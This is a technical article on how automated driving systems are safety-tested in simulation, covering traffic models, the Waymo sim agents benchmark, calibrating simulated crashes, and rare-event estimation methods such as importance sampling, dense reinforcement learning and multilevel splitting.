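Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed and s* is the desired gap, which consists of a standing distance s₀, the distance covered in a time headway T, and an extra margin when closing in on the car ahead. The constants a and b are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking. Suppose a driver is going 12 metres per second, wants to go 15, and is 20 metres behind the car ahead, with s₀ = 2.5 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, and a = 2 and b = 2.5 metres per second squared. The driver brakes at 0.9 metres per second squared if the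 car ahead is going equally fast, and at 2.9 if it is 3 metres per second slower. A separate rule moves the driver into the next lane if the gap there is large enough and the lane is either faster or on the driver's route.

SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator, uses rules of this kind. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, set it up with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters and varied the drivers by randomizing values such as reaction time. Testers can see why a SUMO car changed lanes, and can make it more aggressive by changing a parameter. But SUMO has no driveways or parking lots, its pedestrians keep to pavements and crossings, and its drivers cannot make a three-point turn. Liang also had to add commands to stop cars parked at the roadside from driving off when the simulation began.

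Other models take their probabilities from recorded driving. In the simplest version, modellers group recorded moments by speed, gap and closing speed, and count how often drivers braked, held speed or accelerated in each group. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) used recordings from two University of Michigan programmes to build highway traffic. Counting becomes impractical in cities, because describing six neighbouring road users by distance and speed takes 12 numbers, and dividing each into ten intervals would make a trillion groups, nearly all empty.

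Neural networks can estimate what drivers would do in the empty groups. SMART, which several newer models build on, cuts movement into short pieces and predicts each road user's next piece, much as a language model predicts the next word. *RLFTSim* (2026), which refines SMART with reinforcement learning, notes that the half-second pieces may make agents less responsive in fast-changing traffic. Developers can also train agents mainly by letting them drive among copies of themselves. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds a small amount of recorded driving to keep such agents close to human behaviour.

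The choice of traffic model affects the test result, so a score from one kind of traffic does not carry over to another. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the same planner, trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, scored 65 among traffic agents also trained with PPO, 60 among rule-based agents and 57 among SMART agents.

### How small errors accumulate

A network that imitates people learns from the situations people get into. If it sets a car's heading half a degree wrong at 15 metres per second and doesn't correct it, the car is about a metre off course after 8 seconds. People seldom drive a metre out of line, so the network has few examples of how to recover, and its next action is likely to be worse. The other simulated drivers respond to the misplaced car, which puts them in unfamiliar situations too.

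Liang ran three simulators for 60 seconds, starting from recorded scenes:

| Simulator | How its drivers work | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Rules | 0.47% | 0.73% |
| SMART | Learned | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | Learned | 25.07% | 15.26% |

Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable over long runs than representative learned simulators. Compared with SMART, however, SUMO was better only at keeping cars on the road, and SMART's cars collided slightly less often. A low average can also hide a sudden breakdown. In one SMART run, traffic at a large junction looked reasonable for 48 seconds, until left-turning cars failed to give way and several collisions followed. In a TrafficBots run, a car left the road after 30 seconds and by 50 seconds was following no path.

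### Waymo's ranking of traffic models

The best-known comparison of traffic models, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, uses much shorter runs. Entrants receive a map and one second of recorded traffic, and produce 32 possible continuations of 8 seconds each. They must model the ADS separately from other road users so that a new version of the ADS could replace the modeled one.

Only one continuation happened, so the score measures how probable that continuation is under the simulations. If half of the simulated speeds fall in the same interval as the recorded speed, that speed gets a likelihood of 0.5. The final score is a weighted average of the likelihoods for motion, interaction with others and use of the road.

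Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but its *Challenges* page lists the leaderboards as still active. *RLFTSim* lists the best results under the 2025 scoring rules as 0.7867 for its own model, 0.7861 for TrajTok and 0.7856 for another refinement of SMART. Cars that continue at constant velocity score about 0.40, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026). Under the 2024 rules, SUMO scored 0.653 and the best model in Liang's comparison scored 0.751.

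The differences between the top scores are too small to guide a choice of simulator. *RLFTSim* also trained its model on the score itself, and notes that scores may be levelling off because of weaknesses in the metric. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, found several such weaknesses. On recordings without collisions or off-road driving, an exact copy of the human drivers scored 0.82 and random driving scored 0.454. In a sample of 5,000 uncleaned scenes, 4.2% of recorded trajectories included a collision and 16.3% left the road, almost all of which she attributes to labelling errors. An otherwise exact copy with those events removed scored only 0.72, because the metric penalised it for not reproducing errors in the data.

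The score also does not reflect when events occur, so a car that collides once in a run gets the same collision score as one that collides at every step. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, SMART outscored the self-play agents, 0.755 to 0.725, although it collided more often. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the challenge scores only selected road users, and that measuring all of them better shows whether the whole scene is safe. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a model's traffic can be used to estimate crash rates.

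### Generated worlds

These traffic models move boxes on a map, and another program has to produce what the sensors would detect. A world model can generate the traffic and the sensor data together. Waymo (2026) built the Waymo World Model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can control the simulation by entering driving commands, by changing the road layout, traffic lights and other road users, or by describing the weather and events in words.

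The driving commands let engineers test whether the ADS could safely have proceeded in a situation where it yielded. Simulators that reconstruct a scene purely from recorded images produce flawed images when the car strays far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded the new view. The Waymo World Model generates the missing parts, which keeps the image intact, but those parts may not match the real scene. For example, they may omit a cyclist who was behind a street corner that no camera recorded.

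Waymo's examples, which include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant, show what the model can depict, but Waymo gives no measurements of how closely the simulated road users behave like real ones. Simulating an event on request also doesn't show how often it happens on real roads, so these worlds are better suited to finding failures than to estimating their rate.

Long runs are difficult here too. Waymo says longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable, and it built a more efficient variant for them. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes the underlying model as staying consistent for minutes, which is long enough for a difficult junction but not for most trips. Sun and colleagues criticised earlier world models because road users' behaviour and the physics became less plausible as runs grew longer.

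### Putting human error into the traffic

Realistic crashes are harder to simulate than realistic driving. If SMART's 0.35% is the share of simulated vehicles that collide in a minute, and those vehicles average 30 miles per hour, each one crashes about every 143 miles, compared with about every 333,000 miles for Michigan's drivers. The recordings that networks learn from contain almost no crashes, so they provide little evidence of how often a near miss should become a crash.

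Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, solved this for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Their simulator, NeuralNDE, predicts the movements of all vehicles together. To limit drift, they trained it against a second network that tried to tell simulated paths from real ones. When the next step would end in a crash, the simulator lets it happen with probability p, and otherwise corrects the vehicles' movements to avoid it. The researchers adjusted p after each batch of runs:

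new p = old p × real crash rate / simulated crash rate

If p = 0.4 produced twice as many crashes as in the records, the next value of p would be 0.2. Each type of crash was then given its own value of p. In about 15,000 simulated hours, with runs of up to an hour, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ in the records.

Liu and colleagues introduce the error earlier, in the driver's attention. At every step, each simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a set time. The result depends on the traffic. Overlooking a car ahead may lead to a rear-end crash, and overlooking one in the next lane may lead to a dangerous cut-in, but often nothing happens.

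To match the crash records, they multiply the probability of each kind of error i by a factor Iᵢ. If error i contributes Aₖᵢ crashes of type k, the simulation should produce

Rₖ = Σ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ

crashes of that type. Suppose that in 8 million simulated miles, overlooking the car ahead causes 8 rear-end crashes, while overlooking a crossing car causes 10 side impacts and 5 rear-end crashes. The simulation then has 13 rear-end crashes and 10 side impacts, but the records for the same distance show 16 and 8. Making the first error 1.5 times as likely and the second 0.8 times as likely gives 8 × 1.5 + 5 × 0.8 = 16 and 10 × 0.8 = 8.

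When there are many types of error and crash, an exact match may be impossible, so an algorithm minimises the total difference. In the formula, doubling an error doubles the crashes it causes, which is roughly true only for small changes. Liu and colleagues therefore keep each factor between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again and repeat the adjustment until the results settle.

### What the match with crash records is worth

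They applied this method to a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, which has an urban arterial road, six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types was also close to that in Ann Arbor.

Liu and colleagues had adjusted the error rates to fit crash records, so a close match was expected. The match shows that the adjustment worked, which was not guaranteed. They take it as confirmation that the environment is realistic, but it is not a successful prediction.

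The simulation can also produce the right number of crashes through two errors that cancel out. If the simulated drivers left more room than real ones, they would crash too rarely, and the calibration would make them less attentive until the total was right. An ADS would then encounter too many inattentive drivers, each with too much room to recover, and its crash rate could be too high or too low. Comparing the simulation's traffic density, speeds and waiting times with those of real traffic could reveal this, but Liu and colleagues had no real data for these measures.

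It is also unclear whether 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ is the right target. Mcity has no public traffic, so it has no crash record of its own. The statewide figure includes long stretches of simple road, while Mcity's junctions are close together. At the roundabout Yan and colleagues studied, the crash rate per mile was about 65 times the statewide rate. A year earlier, Sun and colleagues gave the average human rate as 1.86 × 10⁻⁶, which is 38% lower. Calibrating to that figure could have produced just as close a match.

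Quantities that nobody tuned are a better test of a simulation's realism. Yan and colleagues calibrated only the rate and types of crashes, but their simulation also closely reproduced crash severity, the distances between vehicles in near misses and post-encroachment times. These results cover only human drivers among other human drivers, though, and Yan and colleagues caution that drivers may behave differently around an automated car.

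### What long runs reveal

During a long run, an ADS's own driving can put it in danger. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, a car cut in sharply ahead of Autoware, an open-source driving system, which braked hard to a complete stop. The other car drove away, and Autoware set off again so slowly that the car behind ran into it. Autoware would have passed a cut-in test that ended when the danger in front was over. The driver behind was mainly at fault, but the slow restart gave that driver more time to make a mistake. If an inattentive driver is equally likely to arrive in any second, a car that takes 12 seconds to regain speed is three times as exposed as one that takes 4.

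Liu and colleagues also saw Autoware create a hazard when nobody had done anything wrong. It stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light and blocked the traffic behind it. It had predicted that a car approaching from the side would drive through the junction, because its prediction software did not account for that car's red light.

Other effects build up along the route. When TeraSim closes a lane, the simulated drivers slow down, queue and change their routes, so an ADS may meet the congestion well before it reaches the roadworks. A very cautious ADS could also cause a build-up itself by leaving a large gap ahead. Another car may move into the gap, and each time the ADS drops back to restore it, another car can move in.

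Even these tests are short compared with a working day. Liu and colleagues' simulator restarts after every lap of Mcity, so problems that take hours to develop, such as dirt collecting on a sensor, would not appear. Longer runs would need traffic that stays realistic for longer, which Liu and colleagues describe as a significant remaining challenge. If the traffic became unrealistic, testers could not easily tell whether a strange crash after an hour came from the ADS or from simulated drivers who no longer behaved like humans.

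## How a crash rate is estimated from rare events

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate in simulated traffic is plain sampling: run n tests, count the crashes and divide. If each test has a probability p of ending in a crash, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Researchers often ask for a 90% confidence interval that reaches no further than 30% of the estimate on either side. Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, this requires

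1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.3p

n = 1.645² (1 − p) / (0.3² p) ≈ 30 / p.

Testers therefore have to see about 30 crashes, however rare crashes are. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues ran a simple driving model along 400-metre stretches of simulated two-lane highway. The model crashed with a probability of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, or about once every 1.6 million miles. For that probability, the formula gives 1.9 × 10⁸ tests, the number they report. That is about 47 million miles of simulated driving for one version of the software. Narrowing the interval from 30% to 10% would take nine times as many tests.

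### Importance sampling

Testers can save most of this effort by making dangerous events more common and correcting for the change. Let x be a whole run, P(x) its probability in naturalistic traffic, and P(A | x) the probability that it ends in a crash. The crash rate is

P(A) = Σ P(A | x) P(x),

summed over all possible runs. Now let q(x) be the probability of the same run in a more dangerous simulation. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

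P(A) = Σ [P(A | x) × P(x)/q(x)] × q(x).

This is the average of the expression in square brackets over runs drawn from q. Testers can therefore run the dangerous simulation, weight each crash by W(x) = P(x)/q(x), and divide the sum of these weights by the total number of tests, including those without a crash.

Suppose a neighbouring driver cuts in sharply in one test in 10,000, and the ADS crashes in 10% of sharp cut-ins and at no other time. The true rate is 1 crash in 100,000 tests, so plain sampling needs about 3 million tests to reach the 30% interval. If testers make the driver cut in during half the tests, they weight each crash by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 1,000 tests they expect 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000 again. With this method, about 570 tests are enough to reach the same interval.

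In continuous traffic, the probability of a run is a product over time steps, so the weight is one too:

W(x) = [P(u(0) | s(0)) / q(u(0) | s(0))] × [P(u(1) | s(1)) / q(u(1) | s(1))] × …

As before, s(k) is the state at step k and u(k) is what the other road users do. Suppose testers raise the chance of a car pulling out from 0.001 to 0.1 at one step, and the chance of it braking hard from 0.01 to 0.2 at a later one. A run with both events has a weight of (0.001 / 0.1) × (0.01 / 0.2) = 0.0005. If the car does not pull out, that step contributes a factor of 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11. Steps that testers leave alone contribute a factor of 1. The ADS's own decisions do not appear in the formula because testers do not alter them. The method therefore works even when the ADS is a black box.

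### How a few large weights ruin an estimate

The correction is valid only if q(x) is above zero for every run that could end in a crash in naturalistic traffic. Suppose the ADS in the example also hits the car ahead in one ordinary test in 100,000, which doubles its crash rate. If testers made the driver cut in during every test, they would never see this fault, and more tests would only narrow the interval around half the true rate.

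Leaving half the tests ordinary satisfies the condition, but the estimate can still be far from the true rate. An ordinary crash now has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a cut-in crash, and there is only a 0.5% chance of seeing one in 1,000 tests. Testers who don't see one will estimate about half the true rate, while a single ordinary crash will add 2 / 1,000 to the estimate and make it about 100 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly right, but no single estimate is likely to be close. The confidence interval doesn't show this error, because testers calculate it from the weights they have seen.

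Weights also become more uneven as testers change the odds of more choices. Suppose a driver chooses between two equally likely actions, the choice does not affect whether a crash occurs, and testers change the odds to 60:40. This raises the average squared weight and the number of tests required by about 4%. Changing a hundred such choices multiplies both by 59, and changing 400 multiplies them by about 12 million. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) cites theoretical work that relates the required sample size to the average squared weight, or to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

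According to *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, this divergence grows in traffic with the number of vehicles multiplied by the number of time steps, and the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the divergence. Slightly altering every vehicle's behaviour at every time step is therefore a bad way to speed up a test.

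### Altering one vehicle at a time

The same paper's solution is to alter very few choices. Most crashes involve few vehicles for a short time. In 2018, about 91.5% of fatal injuries on US roads came from crashes with only one or two vehicles. In the resulting naturalistic and adversarial environment, the simulator gives every possible manoeuvre u of each nearby vehicle a criticality,

V(u | s) = P(u | s) × P(A | s, u),

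which is the chance that a driver makes the manoeuvre in state s, multiplied by the chance that it then leads to a crash with the ADS. Impossible manoeuvres and harmless ones both score zero. Adding up V over a vehicle's manoeuvres gives its total, C(s). At each step, the simulator alters only the vehicle with the highest total, and if every total is zero, it alters nobody. The chosen vehicle draws its manoeuvre from a mixture of normal and dangerous behaviour:

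q(u | s) = εP(u | s) + (1 − ε) V(u | s) / C(s).

With ε = 0.5 and illustrative probabilities, this gives:

| Manoeuvre | Normal probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2.0 |
| Brake hard | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.130 | 0.077 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.0003 | 0.3755 | 0.0027 |

The test makes the cut-in 375 times as likely, but braking only 13 times as likely. Since q is always at least εP, the condition on q holds, and no single step can have a weight above 1/ε, which is 2 here. Liu and colleagues give a different formula for the method, εV/C with ε = 3,000. Its values add up to 3,000 instead of 1, so it is not a probability distribution as printed.

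Testers cannot calculate the chance of a crash exactly because they do not know how the ADS will react. They estimate it with a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the ADS. The 2021 experiments used the Intelligent Driver Model with a rule for lane changes, and Liu and colleagues used a model of a human driver.

In the 2021 highway experiments, the simulator altered only 1.5% to 1.7% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres. The number of tests needed for the 30% interval fell from 43.9 million to 87,400 for an ADS built from the same rules as the surrogate, and from 141 million to 23,200 for one trained by reinforcement learning. On 500 processor cores, testing the rule-based ADS took 19 hours with plain sampling and just over three minutes on average in the altered environment with ε = 0.5.

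The savings are large, but their exact size is less certain. When the researchers repeated the tests of the second ADS ten times at each of three values of ε, the average number of tests ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, well below the 23,200 in the main comparison. Some variation is unavoidable, because testers stop when the interval looks narrow enough, and a single crash with a large weight can widen it again.

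### Dense reinforcement learning

A fixed ε becomes a problem on longer trips. The simulator altered up to 6.5 manoeuvres per mile, so a 400-metre test contained one or two, but a 25-kilometre trip would contain about 100 at the same rate. With ε = 0.5, a trip's weight could then range from almost zero to 2¹⁰⁰. To make interventions more selective, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre at each critical moment. The simulator still uses criticality to pick the vehicle and the manoeuvre.

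Such a network is hard to train because crashes are rare. It learns by trial and error, but almost all the time steps in its training data are unrelated to crashes, and random variation in those steps obscures what the network could learn from the few that are related. Feng and colleagues call this the curse of rarity.

Their remedy, dense reinforcement learning, trains only on critical states. A state is uncritical if nothing the surrounding drivers do next would change the chance of a crash. The algorithm deletes the uncritical states from each run and joins the rest. For example, a 13-second run has 130 steps, but if only steps 40, 95 and 126 are critical, the network trains on just those three. Training can then link a crash at the end directly to the choices that led to it.

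Feng and colleagues prove that deleting uncritical states leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. They also prove that keeping 1% of the states cuts the variance to at most 1% of its original value, under an independence assumption that they consider reasonable early in training. In one experiment, a network controlled the eight cars nearest the ADS and earned a reward for each crash. The deletions removed 99.3% of the steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. An identical network trained on all the steps made no progress.

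Estimating a crash rate requires more than causing crashes, because their weights also have to be fairly even. The reward for this task is therefore zero for a run without a crash, and for a run with one it is

−W(x) × W_b(x),

where W is the run's weight under the network's current policy and W_b is its weight under the policy that generated the training run. Crashes with large weights incur the largest penalty, which pushes the network to produce them more often and so reduce their weights.

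If the network generates its own training runs, it can also improve its score under this reward by avoiding crashes that are hard to produce. Those crashes then disappear from the training data, and the final estimate is too low. Feng and colleagues saw this underestimate in an experiment. They prevented it by generating the training runs with a fixed policy, which makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments and otherwise follows normal behaviour.

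The table gives the number of tests needed for the 30% interval:

| Simulated road and length of test | Plain sampling | Trained environment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁴ | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 400 m | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁴ | 2,300 times |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 × 10⁶ | 4.5 × 10³ | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1.8 × 10³ | 940 times |
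| German roundabout | 8.9 × 10⁶ | 3.8 × 10³ | 2,400 times |

In the two-lane highway tests, crashes were about 20,000 times as common as in normal traffic, at 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test, but the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold. Because the crashes had unequal weights, the 91,000 tests would contain about 290 crashes, compared with the 30 that plain sampling needs. Long trips also save less driving than the number of tests suggests. The 1,800 trips of 25 kilometres total 45,000 kilometres, compared with about 18,000 for the 400-metre tests on the same road.

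Feng and colleagues checked the two-lane result directly by also running 234 million tests in normal simulated traffic. The weighted results matched these tests, within the precision of the estimates, in the rates of different crash types, the speed differences at impact and the distances in near misses. This is good evidence that the reweighting works for a system simple enough to simulate hundreds of millions of times.

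### The track tests

The same paper reports tests of a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, on a 4-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the urban roads at Mcity. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the car by radio and received the car's position in return. The estimates reached the 30% interval after about 156 tests on the highway and 117 at Mcity, compared with 2.5 × 10⁷ and 2.1 × 10⁷ for plain sampling.

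These reductions, of more than 100,000 times, are much larger than those in simulation, partly because the problem was easier. The researchers expected the full traffic model to require around 10,000 laps even after the speed-up, too many for a university group, so they used simplified driver models instead. The track results show that the method can run on a physical car, but the crash rates apply to driving among those simplified drivers, and nobody could check them against 25 million ordinary laps.

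The tests also left out much of what can go wrong. Feng and colleagues varied only the traffic and the road layout, two of the six layers used to describe scenarios. The calculation did not include weather, and because Autoware received the other cars' positions by radio, the tests could not reveal a failure to detect them. Including such failures would require a probability for each kind of perception error as well as for each manoeuvre.

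### Multilevel splitting

Another method, multilevel splitting, reaches rare events in stages, without choosing a more dangerous distribution in advance. It dates to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 on particles passing through a barrier. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) gives subset simulation as another name for the adaptive version, which sets the stages as it runs.

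Suppose the time to collision (TTC) falls below 0.1 seconds in one run in 10,000. Testers start with 1,000 runs and keep the 100 with the lowest TTC, which might all be below 2 seconds. They replace the other 900 with new variations of these 100, accepting only variations that also stay below 2 seconds. The most dangerous 100 of the new group might be below 1.2 seconds, and those of the next below 0.6. After the fourth selection the threshold reaches 0.1 seconds, and the estimate is the product of the four shares:

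P(TTC < 0.1) = P(TTC < 2) × P(TTC < 1.2 | TTC < 2) × P(TTC < 0.6 | TTC < 1.2) × P(TTC < 0.1 | TTC < 0.6) = 0.1⁴.

In the ideal case, where the variations are independent and testers can use all of them, this takes about 3,700 runs and gives an interval of about 31%. Plain sampling would take 300,000 runs. For an event with a probability of one in 10 million, splitting would need about 12,000 runs and plain sampling 300 million. If p is the event's probability, the number of stages in splitting grows with the logarithm of 1/p, and each stage needs more runs to keep the same precision. The total number of runs therefore grows roughly with the square of that logarithm, while in plain sampling it grows with 1/p.

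The gains in practice have been smaller. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's Level 2 driver-assistance system. In CARLA simulations lasting up to 10 seconds, OpenPilot drove among five other vehicles in varying weather. TTC fell below 0.1 seconds in roughly one run in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles. Splitting beat plain sampling only for events rarer than about one in 1,000, and it reduced the variance by at most a factor of ten. The reference value is itself rough, since 160,000 plain runs with a failure rate of one in 10,000 contain only about 16 failures.

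The researchers then trained a generative model on the failures that splitting had found, and used it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by about a factor of 100, even after counting the runs spent on splitting. The failures fell into four groups, which differed mainly in weather and in the relative speed of the vehicles. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planner made poor use of that information and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed this fault. The simulation did not include radar, which most cars with OpenPilot have, so some of these crashes might not happen on the road.

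Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, compared splitting with importance sampling on a four-second lane change. Random errors in detecting other vehicles were the only source of variation. The table shows the estimated probability of breaking each of four traffic rules:

| Rule | Reference (100,000 plain runs) | 250 plain runs | Fixed importance sampling | Adaptive importance sampling | Splitting |
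|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.012 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0088 |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 0.0015 |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.0036 | 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0047 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00035 |

Both kinds of importance sampling failed badly. The fixed version made the car miss half of all obstacles, so a few runs with large weights dominated the result. The adaptive version used the cross-entropy method, which refits the sampling distribution to the most dangerous 10% of runs after each batch. For the rule on holding up traffic, it produced more and more violations while its estimate kept falling, which suggests it had narrowed to a small set of very improbable failures.

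The samplers in the table could alter every detection at each of 40 time steps, which is when weights become most uneven. Feng and colleagues alter one vehicle at a few moments, so these results are not evidence against their naturalistic and adversarial environment.

The comparison also favors splitting somewhat. At the settings used, splitting would take about 1,700 full or partial runs to reach a probability of 0.002, while plain sampling had only 250 runs. Plain sampling found no cases of unnecessary braking in those runs, but would be expected to find three or four in 1,700. For the rule with the rarest violations, splitting's estimate was seven times the reference value, which is based on only about five violations.

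Splitting depends on a score that falls steadily as danger approaches. If all the remaining runs have the same score, testers cannot tell which to keep, and the process stops. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that this happened too often on the rarest rule when they discarded too many or too few runs per round. Their version also copies a run up to the moment it crosses the threshold and simulates a new ending, so testers must be able to save and restore the ADS's state mid-run. Norden and colleagues avoided the need to restore state by changing the conditions slightly and repeating the whole run.

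Splitting needs no formula for the dangerous distribution. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), it also scales better to many variables than the cross-entropy method. Importance sampling is more efficient when testers already know roughly where the failures are. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the two methods for systems that can fail in several separate ways, much as Norden and colleagues did with OpenPilot.

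### When the surrogate differs from the tested system

The naturalistic and adversarial environment relies on the surrogate to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous. If the surrogate brakes earlier than the ADS, it avoids some crashes that the ADS would have. The simulator then gives those manoeuvres a criticality of zero and does not make them more common. The ADS crashes they cause are very rare in the test and have a large weight when they occur, like the ordinary crashes in the earlier example.

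Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a simulated overtaking manoeuvre in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. When they built the environment from an overly cautious surrogate, the estimated crash rate did not converge to the rate from plain sampling. Combining three surrogates, with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles, fixed this for all three systems they tested, because at least one surrogate accounted for each kind of danger.

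An equal mixture is inefficient, since it spends tests on dangers that a particular ADS handles well. Yang and colleagues therefore ran 35,000 to 49,000 preliminary tests to learn how the ADS differed from each surrogate, and adjusted the mixture to fit. This reduced the number of tests by a further 22% to 38%:

| System tested | Plain sampling | Equal mixture | Adjusted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
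| Intelligent Driver Model | 1.23 × 10⁸ | 4.46 × 10⁶ | 2.78 × 10⁶ |
| The same model, recalibrated | 7.01 × 10⁷ | 1.94 × 10⁶ | 1.52 × 10⁶ |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 1.57 × 10⁸ | 5.74 × 10⁶ | 3.67 × 10⁶ |

Even the adjusted mixture was only 43 to 46 times as efficient as plain sampling, whereas Feng and colleagues report factors in the thousands. The scenarios differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that a speed-up measured on one system and road does not carry over to another. The first system was an easy case because it was identical to one of the surrogates. No mixture helps with a danger that all the surrogates miss, such as a planner that ignores a warning from a blinded camera.

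Commercial systems are harder to imitate than these simple models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that learned importance-sampling methods had been demonstrated only on simpler academic planners, although Norden and colleagues had used one on OpenPilot. The 2026 study tested a commercial automated truck's software in a highway cut-in, with errors in the software's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based sampler both found failures where plain sampling found none. This is encouraging for finding faults, but it leaves no count of failures from plain sampling to check an estimated rate against.

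A poor surrogate wastes tests and can cause crashes to be missed, but if ε is above zero, enough further testing would correct the estimate. Errors in the traffic model remain however many tests are run, because the model supplies P(x), which is part of every weight. Norden and colleagues point out that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic models of human behaviour. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, for example, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be about half the true rate.

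## One driving system put through both kinds of test

In a two-part study published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in both scripted scenarios and continuous traffic. Its operational design domain (ODD) was city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather. In both tests, the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them. The failures below are therefore faults in prediction, planning or control.

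### Fourteen competencies

The scenario half tests 14 skills, or competencies, which the researchers chose with the help of a scenario library from Mcity (2019). The crash types these skills represent made up 63.3% of crashes reported in 2021 in Washtenaw County, Michigan, which includes Ann Arbor. That figure overstates the coverage, because one rear-end scenario does not represent every rear-end crash.

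Two numbers define each cut-in test case: the gap between the cars when the other car starts to change lanes, and the difference in their speeds. The other car then changes lanes at a constant speed, whatever Autoware does. Liu and colleagues used 11,701 cut-ins from the Argoverse 2 recordings to find which combinations occur in traffic and how hard people brake. They graded each combination by its required deceleration, calculated from the closing speed and the gap.

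| Risk level | Braking needed (m/s²) | Basis for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 | – |
| Low | 0.27–1.96 | 80% of recorded drivers braked harder |
| Medium | 1.96–4.41 | 10% braked harder |
| High | 4.41–7.06 | 1% braked harder |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | Limit of tyre grip on a dry road |

At a closing speed of 4 metres per second, for example, a gap of 10 metres is low risk, 4 metres is medium and 1.5 metres is high. The researchers left out trivial and infeasible cases and sampled the high-risk region most densely. The 14 competencies have 783 cases in total, 36 of them cut-ins. Autoware drove each case three times, and one collision in any run meant it failed the whole competency.

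### What the confidence formula assumes

To generalise from 36 cut-ins to all the others, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Cases count as similar to case c if they lie within a radius of 1/δ(c), where δ(c) is the risk assigned to c, so riskier cases have smaller neighbourhoods. If high-risk cases have four times the δ of low-risk ones, their neighbourhoods have a quarter of the radius and a sixteenth of the area, and covering the same region takes 16 times as many cases.

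The confidence after n passed cases is

Conf(n) = 1 − ∫ p(c) q(c) dc.

Here p(c) is the chance that the car would fail case c despite its earlier passes. It is higher for riskier cases and falls with each nearby case the car passes. The weight q(c) is proportional to the radius, so easy cases count more. The integral is the average chance of failure over all the neighbourhoods, and testers add cases until the confidence exceeds a target, here 95%.

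An average can hide a weakness in the hard cases. If easy cases carry three-quarters of the weight and have a 2% chance of failure, and hard cases carry the rest and have a 10% chance, the average chance of failure is 4% and the confidence is 96%.

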